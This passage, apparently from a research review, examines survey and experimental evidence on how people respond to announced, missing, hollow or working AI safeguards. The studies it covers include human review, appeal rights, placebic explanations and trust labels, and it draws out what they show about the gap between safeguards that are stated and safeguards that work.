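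This calculation is only indirect evidence. The 43 per cent is an average over four statements, some of which concern safeguards in general, so satisfied respondents might have been thinking of a company's own precautions. Others may have agreed because they had no strong view. The EU's AI Act had also come into force in August 2024, a few months before the Czechs answered, so the confidence of respondents who did not know the rules may have been partly right by accident.

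Other polls show that many people do not presume that safeguards are in place. The Future of Life Institute (2025), which campaigns on the dangers of advanced AI, found that half of Americans expect companies to develop expert-level AI with minimal safeguards. A CBS News poll found that most Americans also doubt that government policy will ensure the appropriate use of AI. However, these questions concern future systems and national policy, and someone can be pessimistic about both while assuming that the chatbot in a banking app has passed some test.

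Many people don't know where AI is used. In the Ada Lovelace survey, only 18 per cent had heard of AI for assessing eligibility for benefits such as Universal Credit, while 93 per cent had heard of driverless cars. Claimants who assume an official reads their form would not think to ask how a machine is overseen. Pew Research Center's *Americans want transparency when AI is used in their healthcare* (2026), based on a June survey of 3,488 adults, reports that Americans want their doctors to tell them when they use AI.

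### What people say and what they do

It is easy to agree with a proposal in a survey, and people often agree with proposals that are in tension with each other. In the Melbourne study, 65 per cent wanted the industry that develops or uses AI to regulate it, and 64 per cent wanted a dedicated independent regulator, so at least 29 per cent wanted both. The two can coexist, but a government has to decide which has final authority. Researchers at the University of Maryland gave Americans arguments for and against a compulsory government test for AI that makes life-changing decisions. Between 59 and 69 per cent found the arguments against it convincing, and between 77 and 84 per cent found the arguments for it convincing, so more than a third must have found both sides convincing.

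Survey answers are more informative when the question mentions a tradeoff. In a 2025 survey by Gallup and the Special Competitive Studies Project, 97 per cent of Americans agreed that AI safety and security should be subject to rules, according to the advocacy group Public Citizen. When people were asked to choose between safety rules and faster development, Gallup found that 80 per cent would keep the rules even if AI developed more slowly, and 9 per cent preferred speed. Support for rules despite a slowdown should be taken seriously, but the slowdown was hypothetical and would affect the country as a whole, and Gallup did not ask which rules people wanted to keep.

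People's behaviour can differ from their survey answers when acting on a concern would mean giving up something useful. The British government's science and technology department (DSIT, 2026) surveyed 30,698 people between November 2025 and March 2026. While 74 per cent were concerned that AI might give inaccurate information, 59 per cent had used generative AI in the previous three months. At least about a third of adults must therefore have used it despite this concern.

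BSI's *Half of children have AI toys despite safety concerns* (2026) reports a survey of 1,000 British parents, 91 per cent of whom said that a recognised safety mark for AI toys would be important. No widely recognised mark of this kind exists, but half of the children already had an AI toy or learning device. BSI, the national standards body, sells product testing and so would benefit from such a mark. In the United States, Common Sense Media (2026) found that nearly half of parents had bought or considered buying AI toys, although nearly three in four worried that one might say something inappropriate, untrue or unsafe to their child.

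Parents might buy these toys because they assume that ordinary toy-safety rules cover them. The CE and UKCA marks on toys in British shops show that a toy meets requirements on risks such as choking, and a hurried buyer could easily think they also cover what the toy says. Or parents might know that nobody has checked the toy's conversation and decide that it is worth the risk. The widespread worry about content is some evidence against the first explanation, but the surveys included no question about what parents thought the marks meant, so they cannot show which explanation is right.

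Opinion surveys cannot show whether a safeguard works, since most respondents have never seen one in operation. Employees in the Melbourne survey were better placed to judge, because many of them use AI at work and can check what it produces. Two in three said they had relied on its output without evaluating it, and more than half said they had made mistakes in their work because of AI. These self-reports describe everyday office work and do not measure formal review. But the same survey found that 84 per cent of people would be more willing to trust an AI system if a human could step in to correct it, and the question did not specify how often the human would check the system.

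## Survey experiments on oversight, appeals and stated safeguards

When people say in a survey that human control would make them trust AI more, they are predicting their own reaction. Researchers can measure that reaction by telling some randomly chosen people about a safeguard and not telling others. In 2021, Naomi Aoki of the University of Tokyo published an early online experiment of this kind, on nursing care plans prepared with the help of AI. People trusted this use of AI more when they were assured that humans were still "in the decision loop".

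Detailed assurances about safeguards barely changed Belgians' trust in government AI projects. In *Governmental AI projects and perceived trustworthiness*, Kleizen, van Dooren and Verhoest described three federal projects to Belgians: spotting damaged roads, predicting tax fraud and tracking crowds through their mobile phones. All participants also read that independent experts had questions about privacy and data security. The experiment then varied which of three further statements they read. The first said that humans would always be involved, and that civil servants who understood AI would "thoroughly evaluate the outcomes" before any final decision. The second promised checks for discrimination, and the third a tamper-proof record of who had looked at the data. Trust in the projects hardly differed among the eight groups, one for each combination of statements. An earlier experiment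 with the same projects had much the same result, although its statements included supervision by independent data lawyers and a promise that decisions would be fully explainable.

The Belgians' existing attitudes predicted their answers much better. Those who worried about privacy trusted the projects less, supported them less and were less willing to give data. One wrote that privacy was "the magic word government uses when it suits them", so a government promise was unlikely to persuade that person. Kleizen and colleagues had also interviewed officials, who expected a particular project's safeguards to win trust, and campaigners, who tended to judge every project by past scandals.

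One explanation for the different results, based on fairness heuristic theory, is that Belgians already had an opinion of their federal government and so had less need to judge it by its procedures. The kind of decision may matter too. A care plan concerns one person, whose circumstances a human might understand better than a machine, while few people want an official's personal attention for a pothole repair.

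*Disentangling Fairness Perceptions in Algorithmic Decision-Making* (Yurrita Semperena, Draws and colleagues, 2023) examined how explanations, human oversight and the chance to contest a decision affect perceived fairness. People thought the procedure was fairer if they could contest the decision, but the study found no evidence that oversight made a difference. *A Methodological Framework and Questionnaire for Investigating Perceived Algorithmic Fairness* (2025) concludes that the mere presence of oversight may not be enough to make a procedure seem fair.

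### Human involvement against accuracy

People in these experiments did not have to give anything up to get a human reviewer. *Citizens’ acceptance of artificial intelligence in public services* (Horvath, James and colleagues, 2023) reports an experiment that required trade-offs. Between 19 and 23 December 2019, 2,143 people in the United Kingdom compared pairs of AI-assisted systems for processing permits and picked the one they preferred from each pair. Everyone saw five pairs of systems that the Home Office might use for work visas, then five pairs for residents' parking permits. For a random half, the council gave out parking permits by location and its officials had little discretion. For the other half, it gave them out by need and caring responsibilities, and officials had a lot of discretion.

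The algorithm made 100, 75, 50 or 25 per cent of the decision and an administrator made the rest. The algorithm was correct 80, 90 or 99 per cent of the time. The researchers varied these features independently, so a respondent might choose between a highly accurate algorithm that decided alone and a less accurate one with a lot of human involvement. The systems also differed in cost, whether applicants could appeal and whether anyone could find out how the algorithm worked. The visa systems also differed in who developed them, and the parking systems in what happened to applicants' data.

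The table gives the effect of each change on the chance that people chose a system, in percentage points.

| Change to the system | Work visas | Parking, little discretion | Parking, much discretion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human share of the decision rises from 0 to 75% | +4 | +3 | +1 |
| Algorithm's accuracy rises from 80 to 90% | +8 | +7 | +4 |
| Algorithm's accuracy rises from 80 to 99% | +18 | +15 | +11 |
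| Applicants lose the right to appeal | −9 | −11 | −12 |
| Cost rises from £10 to £100 | −8 | −18 | −18 |
| Information about the algorithm is withheld | −3 | −5 | −3 |

More human involvement made systems more popular in two of the three tasks, but greater accuracy increased popularity far more. The visa result is statistically solid, but the 3-point gain for parking permits is significant only at the lenient 10 per cent level, so it could easily be chance. In the task where officials had much discretion, respondents seemed to like a human share of 25 per cent best, though this 4-point preference is also significant only at the 10 per cent level. Horvath and colleagues interpret it as a wish to limit human input. People may prefer an algorithm to a council official when somebody has to judge whose need is greatest.

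Human involvement had even less effect on perceived fairness, which respondents rated separately. A 75 per cent human share slightly raised the fairness rating for the visa task and had no detectable effect on either parking task, while an algorithm with 99 per cent accuracy raised the rating in all three tasks. The preference for humans in the visa task came mainly from people who would rather deal with an official than use an app. Their support rose from 47 per cent when the system had no human share to 54 per cent when the share was largest. Keen app users were indifferent to the human share. Knowing more about AI made no significant difference.

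Horvath and colleagues expected human involvement to compensate for an inaccurate algorithm, but found little sign that it did. In the visa task, the appeal of 99 per cent accuracy was 2 points smaller when a human made three-quarters of the decision than when the algorithm decided alone. That difference is statistically indistinguishable from zero, but its standard error is 2 points, so the true reduction could be as large as about 6 points.

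Even 6 points would be surprisingly small. If an administrator makes three-quarters of a decision, the algorithm's accuracy affects only the remaining quarter. Among respondents who took the description literally, the effect of accuracy should therefore have fallen to about a quarter of its size, from 18 points to 4.5. Respondents seem instead to have treated the human share as a separate advantage rather than as a reason to worry less about the algorithm's mistakes. The layout may have encouraged this. In an example that the researchers reproduce, the row is labelled "Accuracy rate of the computer algorithm", but the entry reads "99% of decisions are correct". Anyone who took this to mean decisions by the whole system would have had no reason to think that a human could improve on it.

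### Why this is not quite a test of sign against substance

The visa task comes close to testing stated safeguards against working ones, because human involvement signals care and accuracy is part of what that care is meant to achieve. When respondents could have only one of the two, they preferred accuracy by a wide margin. An algorithm that decided alone and was right 99 per cent of the time was about 14 points more popular than one that was right 80 per cent of the time and left three-quarters of the decision to a human.

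But the accuracy figure was for the algorithm, and respondents weren't told how good the administrator was. Suppose the benefits office uses an algorithm that gets 80 per cent of 1,000 claims right, leaving 200 errors. A reviewer who catches nine in ten of those errors leaves 20, while one who catches one in ten leaves 180. Horvath and colleagues' descriptions would be the same for both reviewers. The 4 points are therefore what people would give for human involvement of unknown quality, and the figure may be low partly because some respondents doubted that quality. To compare A(1, 1) with A(1, 0), the researchers would have had to tell respondents how many of the algorithm's errors the administrator caught.

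The experiment also had no system without a human. Every description began with the words "An administrator processes the application", even when the algorithm made the whole decision. If mentioning an administrator reassured people, the experiment could not detect it, because every description mentioned one. The small effects in the table show the effect of giving a human a larger share of the decision when one is already nominally involved. They may understate how much an office gains by announcing that a human is involved at all.

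The format probably also led respondents to give accuracy more weight. They saw the figures for two systems side by side and had no reason to doubt them, which made it unusually easy to take the central route, in which people examine the content of a message. Horvath and colleagues acknowledge that in real life people may neither have such complete information nor look for it. An office that announces a review seldom discloses its software's error rate, and claimants who don't know that rate can't give it priority over a reassuring phrase.

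### The value of an appeal

The right to appeal mattered much more to respondents than the human share of decision-making. Removing it lowered a visa system's score by 9 points, about the same as cutting the algorithm's accuracy from 99 to 90 per cent, which lowered it by 10. For parking permits, removing the appeal lowered the score more than that cut in accuracy did. Respondents were willing to accept nine more errors in every hundred decisions to keep the right to appeal. The descriptions omitted who would hear an appeal, how long it would take and how often appeals succeeded, so respondents could not tell whether appeals would correct any of those errors.

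Together with Yurrita Semperena and colleagues' finding on contestability, this suggests that people distinguish between safeguards they can use and safeguards the office operates for them. An appeal lets applicants respond to a refusal, and it gives them the kind of voice that people value, according to procedural-justice research. A reviewer works out of sight, and applicants can't call on one. An appeal is also easier to picture than "25 per cent of the decision".

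People might also value an appeal because algorithms make mistakes, in which case they should value it more when the algorithm is less accurate. Horvath and colleagues' analysis of combinations concerns human involvement, so it does not test this. If people wanted an appeal just as much when the system was almost always accurate, they would probably value the right to appeal for its own sake.

### Learning that a safeguard is missing

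An experiment about AI with subjective experience suggests that people react more strongly to a missing safeguard than to an announced one. Dreksler, Caviola and colleagues (2025), in *Subjective Experience in AI Systems*, surveyed 825 American adults and 582 AI researchers in May 2024. Respondents were asked to imagine a technology company's state-of-the-art AI project and to suppose that they believed the AI had subjective experience, meaning that it could perceive and feel. They then rated their support for the project from −2 (strongly oppose) to +2 (strongly support).

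One group in the survey was told that there were no safeguards, another was told that there were, and a control group was told nothing about safeguards. These safeguards would protect the AI from suffering rather than protect people from the AI, so the result is only indirect evidence about safeguards such as human review.

| What respondents heard | Public: average support | Public: share in favour | AI researchers: average support | AI researchers: share in favour |
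|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing about safeguards | 0.04 | 42% | 0.52 | 54% |
| There are no safeguards | −0.70 | 21% | −0.60 | 22% |
| There are safeguards | 0.25 | 48% | 0.54 | 56% |

Among the public, support was 0.95 points higher in the group told that there were safeguards than in the group told that there were none, a large difference on a five-point scale. Most of this difference came from the second group, whose support was 0.74 points lower than the control group's. Support among those told that there were safeguards was only 0.21 points higher than in the control group, so comparing just the two safeguard conditions would overstate the effect of announcing safeguards. When the public and the researchers were analysed together, the group told that there were safeguards did not differ significantly from the control group.

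People would respond this way if they assumed that a serious company had taken precautions. An announcement of safeguards would only confirm what they already thought, while an admission that there were none would surprise them. However, the control group may not have thought about safeguards at all, and the phrase "no safeguards" may have drawn attention to a danger that other respondents overlooked. The AI researchers' answers slightly favour this second explanation. In 2024 they had good reason to know that hardly any company was protecting its AI from suffering, yet their support was almost the same whether they were told about safeguards or told nothing about them.

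Under either explanation, a company with no safeguards would do best to avoid the subject. Silence looks suspicious only to people who know that other companies make announcements, and these respondents had no other companies to compare. If people react in the same way to safeguards that protect the public, a rule forcing deployers to disclose that they have no safeguards might change opinion more than one encouraging them to advertise the safeguards they have.

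### Learning that a safeguard is hollow

A deployer may also have a safeguard that exists only on paper. Wuttke, Rauchfleisch and Jungherr (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence in Government*, tested how people react when they learn this. The 1,198 British respondents each read three scenarios, about tax returns, welfare applications and bail, and saw one of five versions of each at random. Humans did the work in one version, and AI did it quickly and cheaply in another. The other three repeated the benefits of AI and each added one drawback: the state could no longer manage without the AI, nobody could understand its decisions, or people could hardly challenge them.

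In the welfare scenario, the last of these versions is nearly identical to the benefits office with the ninety-second review. A human supervisor officially approves every decision, but after heavy staff cuts, most are "approved without meaningful review." The tax scenario describes the official as a "mere rubber stamp".

Respondents who read only about the benefits of AI trusted the government more than those who read that humans did the work (3.71 versus 3.21 on a seven-point scale). They also felt more strongly that people were losing control over government decisions (about 4.5 versus 4.14). When respondents also read that decisions were hard to challenge, this feeling rose to 5.36 and trust fell below its level in the human version. The other two drawbacks had similar effects. In all three groups that read about a drawback, about two-thirds or more wanted the state to use less AI, even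 though they had just read that it saved time and money.

So people do care when they are told that a review is a sham. This counts against the idea that the word "human" reassures them regardless of what they know about the reviewer's work. It fits the frustration effect, in which a hearing that changes nothing leaves people more resentful than no hearing. An office that wins acceptance by announcing a sham review could lose more acceptance than it gained if claimants found out.

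The size of the effect is harder to interpret because the scenarios combine the empty review with other problems. In the welfare version, the AI also handles the first appeal, and disadvantaged applicants can't afford to go further. The tax version ends by calling the result a "dehumanised bureaucratic apparatus", which makes the intended judgment clear to readers. The bail version is about the difficulty of appealing and has no empty review. The results pool all three versions. In a smaller preliminary study, respondents who read these versions were less likely to believe they could effectively challenge an unfair decision by the state. This confirms that they understood the point about recourse, but it doesn't separate the effect of the failed review from that of the failed appeal.

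Wuttke and colleagues also had no group that read about the same AI with a working review. They compared the AI whose review was exposed as a sham with a system in which humans did the work themselves, so the results can't show what a working review would add. They asked respondents about trust in government in general, control over important decisions and whether the state should use more or less AI, but not whether they accepted the particular system.

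### The human alternative

Part of the rise in trust may have come from the unflattering description of human officials. In the human version of the welfare scenario, a standard application takes four to six weeks, officials sometimes overlook documents, and different officials reach inconsistent decisions. An AI that cuts the wait from weeks to days compares favorably with these officials.

An experiment in eight European countries suggests that such comparisons can change opinions of AI without any new safeguard. The University of Exeter's *Drawing attention to the limitations of human decision making* describes a YouGov survey of 11,000 people by Florian Stoeckel and three colleagues. Respondents estimated how likely they were to face discrimination from an AI system and from human recruiters when applying for a public-sector job. The researchers varied only the order of the questions.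 People who rated human recruiters first saw AI as less problematic, while those who rated AI first became more critical of the humans.

The university describes this as the effect of reminding people that humans can be biased, but respondents read no such reminder. They answered a question about human recruiters, which presumably brought human prejudice to mind. The university reports the direction of the effect but not its size, so it may be small. It still matters for experiments on human oversight, because a question about an official who checks the AI also prompts people to think about officials. Whether that reassures them may depend on whether they remember a helpful official or a prejudiced one. Stoeckel warns that promoters of AI could exploit the comparison by emphasizing human failings instead of showing that a particular system is fair.

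### Who provides the safeguard

In *Governing Artificial Intelligence*, Lundgren and Tallberg (2026) report a much larger experiment, on whole systems of regulation. In December 2025, 14,239 people in Brazil, China, Germany, India, South Africa, the United Kingdom and the United States chose between pairs of proposals for regulating AI at work, in policing and in war. The proposals differed in whether they put safety or innovation first, whether governments or technology companies were in charge, and whether they were national or international.

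People were 12 percentage points more likely to choose a proposal that put safety first. Their preference for government regulation over company self-regulation was about a quarter as large. It was clear in China, Germany, Britain and the United States, but Indians and South Africans had no significant preference, and Brazilians slightly preferred self-regulation. For AI in the workplace, people across the seven countries had no clear preference between the two.

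If these effects add up, a proposal that puts safety first and leaves enforcement to the companies would be about 9 points more popular than one that puts innovation first under government control. That should worry anyone who thinks a safeguard is only as good as its enforcement. In this experiment, "safety" was a proposal's declared aim, and respondents were not told whether the rules would achieve it. They may well have assumed that they would, just as people reassured by an announced review assume it will work. Who was in charge also mattered to respondents, but less than the declared aim.

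### The missing experiments

Two experiments would better distinguish a stated safeguard from a working one. The first would tell participants how effective a safeguard is, for instance that a reviewer catches one error in ten or nine in ten. The second would compare a company's claim about its own safeguard with the same claim from an independent auditor. Searches for 2025 and 2026 studies of either kind found none, though some may exist.

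Evidence from other fields gives some idea of what the second would find. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026), which argues for outside audits of leading AI companies, reports that research in several industries consistently shows that audited claims seem more credible than self-reported ones. People might respond to AI audits the same way. But a lax audit may impress people as much as a strict one, so a useful experiment would also vary the strictness of the audit and tell respondents how many bad safeguards it lets through.

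Researchers could easily adapt Horvath and colleagues' design to test the effect of a reviewer's performance. They would keep the line on the algorithm's accuracy, include some systems with no human at all, and add a line on the share of errors that the reviewer catches. The visa analysis had 1,958 people and standard errors of about 1 point for single features, so a sample of that size would probably detect any effect larger than 3 points. It would be harder to test whether people give the share of errors caught more weight when it comes from an auditor, because that depends on a combination of two features. The standard errors for combinations were about 2 points, so reliably detecting a 4-point difference would take roughly twice as many respondents.

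Such an experiment would still vary only what people hear about a reviewer. To also measure what the reviewer does, researchers need real decisions with known right answers. Oxford Law Blogs' *Putting a Human in the Loop* (2024) describes research in which adding a human made people more willing to use automated decisions but made those decisions less accurate.

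## Experiments that separate the sign of a safeguard from its effect

Yang and colleagues tested AI investment advice at a large German savings bank that was considering letting customers invest in personal loans. They used loans that borrowers had already repaid or defaulted on, so the right decisions were known. This let them measure both how bankers affected the quality of the AI's advice and how customers reacted to hearing that a banker was involved.

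### How the bank produced its advice

The researchers trained a neural network on about a million past loans from an online lending platform. It used seven facts about each loan, such as the interest rate and the borrower's income, to predict whether the borrower would default. When tested on other loans, it was right 73 per cent of the time. It gave each loan one of the bank's seven risk ratings and recommended whether to invest.

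In September 2021, 27 experienced bankers each assessed ten loans, first on their own and then with the AI's risk rating. They did not see whether the AI recommended investing, so they couldn't copy its answer. The bankers had the final say. The researchers drew two of each banker's recommendations at random and paid ten euros for each correct one.

The bankers used their discretion and still disagreed with the AI on 30 per cent of loans after seeing its ratings, down from 41 per cent before. These departures did not improve the advice. The bankers' final recommendations were on average 3 percentage points less accurate than the AI's, a difference that could be due to chance.

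Customers later received advice on ten of the loans. For the version with human involvement, the researchers used the bankers' most common final recommendation on each loan, which differed from the AI's in two cases, both for renovations. The AI recommended investing in a care worker's 5,000-euro loan, but the bankers advised against it. For an engineer who wanted 30,000 euros, the bankers were in favour and the AI was against. Both borrowers repaid, so the bankers had corrected one of the AI's mistakes and added one of their own, and both versions of the advice were right about seven of the ten loans.

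By this measure, the bankers' review was not a working safeguard, although nobody had set it up as a sham. The bankers had expertise, authority and a financial reason to get the answer right, but they spent only about half a minute on each assessment.

### What customers heard and did

Research assistants approached customers at two of the bank's branches in October and November 2021. The researchers excluded seven of the 137 participants for giving the same answers throughout. For each loan, customers had 100 euros to invest or keep, and they decided once without advice and once with it. At least one customer in ten would be paid real money according to one of these decisions.

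| Group | Customers | Who customers heard had produced the advice | Advice they received |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI only | 45 | An AI | The AI's |
| Banker with AI | 42 | A bank manager who worked with an AI and had the final say | The bankers' |
| Banker only | 43 | A bank manager | The bankers', with the AI's part concealed |

The AI and the bankers gave identical advice and risk ratings on four loans. Customers' final decisions on these loans matched the advice 79 per cent of the time when they had heard about a banker working with AI, and 68 per cent when they had heard only about an AI. Across all ten loans, the gap was 15.5 percentage points after adjusting for other differences. If following advice counts as acceptance, this comes close to measuring A(1, 0) − A(0, 0), the effect of announcing a review that does nothing. Customers could not notice that the review added nothing, because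 they learned whether the borrowers had repaid only after making their choices.

Customers who believed that a banker had worked alone followed the advice about as often as those who knew that the banker had worked with an AI, so customers were probably not drawn to the combination itself. They may still have thought that a banker would give better advice than an AI, and the descriptions encouraged this. The group with a banker and an AI read that the banker could use personal expertise to make the assessment "more accurate". Both groups with a banker also read that the banker had no financial reason to mislead them. The AI-only group read about the AI's accuracy but got no comparable assurance about motives.

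### Emotional trust or better advice?

In 2024, Yang and colleagues ran an online experiment to remove these differences. They recruited 100 German speakers and analysed the answers of 87. Everyone received the same advice on the same ten loans and read that it was right in about 70 per cent of cases. They told half the participants that the advice came from an AI, and the other half that it came from a banker who had worked with one. Participants who thought it came from the banker followed it 7.1 points more often. This is less than half the effect at the bank. The flattering description of the banker there may have produced some of that larger effect, but with samples this small the difference could also be chance.

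Before hearing who their adviser was, participants estimated how often an AI, a banker, and a banker with an AI would be right. On average they expected an AI to be right about 70 per cent of the time and a banker significantly less often. Their estimates also only weakly predicted whether they followed the advice. This is good evidence that they followed the banker for some reason other than expecting greater accuracy.

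Yang and colleagues conclude that the banker acted mainly as a peripheral cue, by increasing emotional trust. Their evidence for this is weaker. Emotional trust accounted for only about a sixth of the effect of mentioning the banker, which fell from 7.1 to 5.9 points when they controlled for it. The effect through emotional trust was detectable only among participants who had been unsure of their own decisions, for whom it was about 4 points. On average, the banker's involvement raised belief in the adviser's competence about as much as it raised emotional trust, and neither increase was statistically significant. Participants' answers to the competence questions were also inconsistent with one another, and such a noisy measure can miss a real effect. Participants answered all these questions after making their choices, so some may have reported feelings that fitted what they had just done.

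The bank's customers also seemed to respond more to the banker when the advice rated a loan as risky. The effect was 21 points for riskier loans and 9 for safer ones. That would fit an emotional explanation, since people want reassurance most when they are unsure, but the estimates are imprecise and the difference could be chance.

### When the advice is bad

Yang and colleagues report that customers who heard about a banker working with AI earned 45 per cent more than those who heard only about an AI. This figure exaggerates the gain in money because it comes from an analysis of the logarithm of each payoff plus one. On that scale, losing all 100 euros counts as a fall of 4.6, while doubling them counts as a rise of only 0.7. About eight fewer total losses in every hundred decisions would alone produce the whole result.

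Across all three groups, the average decision was worth 115 euros before the advice and 111 after it. Based on the published loan terms, a customer who followed the bankers' advice exactly would have ended up with about 111 euros per loan, and one who invested in every loan with about 112. The advice steered customers away from two of the three loans that defaulted, but also from one that would have more than doubled their money. A cautious customer might well prefer that result, so the extra reliance did some good, mainly by preventing losses.

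It did so because the advice was right more often than wrong. Suppose a share *q* of recommendations are right, and an announcement makes people follow a larger share of them, the increase being *d*. If people are equally ready to follow good and bad recommendations, the announcement leads them to a right decision in an extra *dq* of cases and to a wrong one in an extra *d*(1 − *q*). When there are only two options, as with these loans, the share of right decisions therefore changes by

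*dq* − *d*(1 − *q*) = *d*(2*q* − 1).

With an increase of 15.5 points and advice that is right 70 per cent of the time, right decisions rise by 6.2 points. If the advice is right half the time, the announcement makes no difference, and if it is right 30 per cent of the time, right decisions fall by 6.2 points. Yang and colleagues themselves warn that a human in the loop could lead people to rely too much on poor advice. (Whether it is acceptable to reassure people by such means when they benefit is a separate moral question.)

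In the benefits office, claimants accept a refusal by not appealing. Suppose the office refuses 1,000 claims and 200 of the refusals are wrong. If announcing a review makes claimants 15 percentage points less likely to appeal, and the review catches nothing, 30 more people will lose money they were owed. The announcement would have weakened an appeal process that might have worked.

### Explanations with no content

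An explanation can also be a safeguard, because someone who sees why a system gave an answer may be able to spot a mistake. But it is easy to produce an explanation that contains no information. In the 1970s, the psychologist Ellen Langer and her colleagues studied how people respond to such explanations from other people. *How model accuracy and explanation fidelity influence user trust in AI* (Papenmeier, Englebienne and Seifert, 2019) recounts that people complied with a request more often if it came with a reason, and that a nonsensical reason worked almost as well as a real one. When the consequences of complying were more serious, people paid attention and a real reason worked better.

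*The Impact of Placebic Explanations on Trust in Intelligent Systems* (Eiband, Buschek and colleagues, 2019) tested for the same effect with a prototype that gave nutrition advice. Thirty people tried it in a laboratory. One group received no explanations, another received real ones, and the third received "placebic" explanations, which contained no information about how the system had reached its recommendation. Placebic and real explanations produced similar levels of trust. With about ten people in each group, however, the experiment could easily have missed a sizeable difference, so it is only weak evidence that the content of an explanation doesn't matter.

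Papenmeier and colleagues obtained a different result from a larger sample. Their 286 participants acted as a social media administrator who had to find offensive tweets. They first sorted 15 tweets by hand, then saw the same tweets with a system's classifications. The system had three versions, which classified 97, 76 and 3 per cent of tweets correctly. The researchers trained the worst version on reversed answers. Some participants saw no explanation. Others saw four highlighted words in each tweet, either those that had most influenced the classification or four chosen at random.

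The system's accuracy affected trust more than the explanations did. With the system that was 76 per cent accurate, random words reduced trust but genuine explanations did not. With the 97 per cent system, both reduced trust. Genuine explanations did not lead people to trust the system that was nearly always wrong.

The participants' ability to check the answers probably explains much of the difference between the two experiments. Anyone can see that a highlighted "the" has nothing to do with whether a tweet is offensive, and these participants had already judged every tweet themselves. Few people can tell whether nutrition advice is right, so an empty explanation of it is harder to recognise. Most benefit claimants likewise don't know the rules well enough to check the reason for a refusal.

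Even real explanations may do little to increase trust. In *Will We Trust What We Don't Understand?*, Ahn, Almaatouq and colleagues (2021) asked 800 people in one experiment and 711 in another to predict whether couples who had met at a speed-dating event would want a second date. Participants made a prediction, saw the AI's and could then revise their own. Some also saw a chart of the factors that most influenced the AI's predictions, either in general or for that couple. Others learned after each prediction what the couple had decided. The researchers measured trust by how far people moved towards the AI's prediction, with 0.5 for moving halfway and 1 for adopting it completely.

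Learning the outcomes raised this measure by about 0.3 standard deviations in both experiments. The charts had about half that effect or less, and Ahn and colleagues found the result too unstable to call an improvement. Participants therefore responded more to evidence that the AI was right than to an account of how it worked. But this AI predicted better than people on average, so the experiments can't show how quickly participants would have abandoned a bad one. People affected by a real system, such as benefit claimants, also rarely get evidence that it was right.

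### Certification labels

A certification label is meant to let buyers rely on a mark instead of checking a product themselves, because someone else has examined it. *Certification Labels for Trustworthy AI* (Scharowski, Benk and colleagues, 2023) tested a real one, the Swiss Digital Initiative's Digital Trust Label. Companies apply for it voluntarily, and auditors check their services against 35 criteria on security, data protection, reliability and fair treatment of users.

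The researchers surveyed 302 people, representative of the Swiss population by age and gender. Each chose one everyday use of AI, such as music recommendations, and one with higher stakes, such as medical diagnosis, and rated their trust in both from 0 to 100. After reading about the label, they rated the same systems again, assuming the systems had received it. Trust rose from 49.4 to 58.5 for the high-stakes uses and from 66.7 to 73.3 for the everyday ones.

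Some of this rise may reflect what participants thought the researchers wanted. They had rated a system, read about a label and then rated the system again, so the purpose was easy to guess. No group rated the systems twice without reading about a label. The label's owner also contributed 2,500 Swiss francs to the survey, but had no part in the design or analysis.

The researchers also interviewed 12 people, some of whom noticed that the label did not cover the AI's accuracy. One wanted it to require 99 per cent accuracy rather than 80. Some interviewees feared that a label without such figures could lead to "blind trust". The label's reliability criteria cover matters such as keeping a service running, so a patient could wrongly take the label on a diagnostic tool as evidence that its diagnoses are usually correct.

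Wischnewski, Krämer and colleagues (2024), in *In seal we trust?*, found no general effect of trust seals on trust in AI systems. Trust increased only when participants trusted the issuing institution. Participants wanted verification most, although they understood seals based on it less than any other kind in the study. People may therefore want outside checks without being able to recognise a seal that represents one.

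Labels had much larger effects in the first two of three experiments in *Beyond Black Boxes* (de Almeida, Glaum and colleagues, 2026). Participants imagined applying for a job at a company that used an AI called MyJob to decide whom to interview. In the first experiment, with 128 people, a simple label raised trust in the system's competence by 0.95 points on a seven-point scale. In the second, with 232 people, a simple label raised it by 2.06 points, and a label that also listed seven principles of trustworthy AI raised it by 2.63. That label only named the principles, and participants learned nothing about how well MyJob had met them.

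The third experiment sampled 846 people broadly representative of the British population by age, gender and ethnicity. The label with the seven principles raised their trust in MyJob's competence by only about 0.8 points, less than a third of its effect in the second experiment. The researchers had recruited the earlier participants, mostly young people living in Germany, through social media and direct messages. The British result is probably a better guide to how the public would react.

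The third experiment also tested whether a label on one product harms others. Participants who had seen a labelled system rated the competence of an unlabelled one at 3.92, compared with 4.21 among those who had seen no label, and were less inclined to use it. They rated the labelled system about 1.1 points more competent than the unlabelled one. Roughly a quarter of this gap came from lower ratings of the unlabelled system, which was the same for both groups.

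*The Impact of AI Trustworthiness Labels on the Perception of AI Products* (Pfeuffer, 2026) used a three-level label shown as a red, yellow or green light. The 100 German-speaking participants saw invented smart fridges and voice assistants with invented brands. They read that the colour showed how far a product met the European Commission's seven criteria for trustworthy AI, but the colours were random.

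Trust, acceptance and willingness to use the products all rose as the label went from red to yellow to green, and participants would pay more for a product with a better label. People who considered themselves knowledgeable about AI reacted more strongly to the colours, rating green products higher and red ones lower. Participants rated unlabelled products about the same as those with a yellow label. They apparently assumed that an unexamined product would be moderately trustworthy, which is a mild form of presuming a safeguard.

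### Why the label experiments disagree

| Experiment | What participants compared | Effect of the label | Reaction to unlabelled systems |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scharowski and colleagues | The same system before and after they learned of its label | Trust up 9.1 points (high stakes) or 6.6 points (low stakes) out of 100 | Not tested after people knew of the label |
| Wischnewski and colleagues | AI systems with and without seals | No general effect, but more trust among people who trusted the issuer | No separate result |
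| de Almeida and colleagues, third experiment | A labelled system and one described as uncertified | Perceived competence up about 0.8 points on a seven-point scale | Perceived competence down 0.3 points after seeing a labelled system |
| Pfeuffer | Products with red, yellow, green or no labels | Trust rose with the level of the label | Rated like products with a yellow label |

Much of the disagreement probably comes from what participants knew about the issuer. De Almeida and colleagues told them that a specialist foundation awarded the label after a panel of experts checked the system. Scharowski and colleagues also explained their label, and Pfeuffer described the official criteria behind the colours. Participants in these studies therefore had good reason to assume that the label meant something. If people trust a label only as much as its issuer, as Wischnewski and colleagues' result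 suggests, a mark from an unknown body on a real product may raise trust very little.

The products were also unfamiliar or imaginary, so participants had little else to judge them by. When the only visible difference between two invented fridges is a green or red light, it is reasonable to prefer the green one. A shopper in a real store also sees a price and a familiar brand, and may remember a friend's complaint, so the same label would probably matter less. Pfeuffer added advertising slogans to some products, and these had no effect, but slogans such as "Listens. Thinks things through." give a shopper little to weigh against a safety rating.

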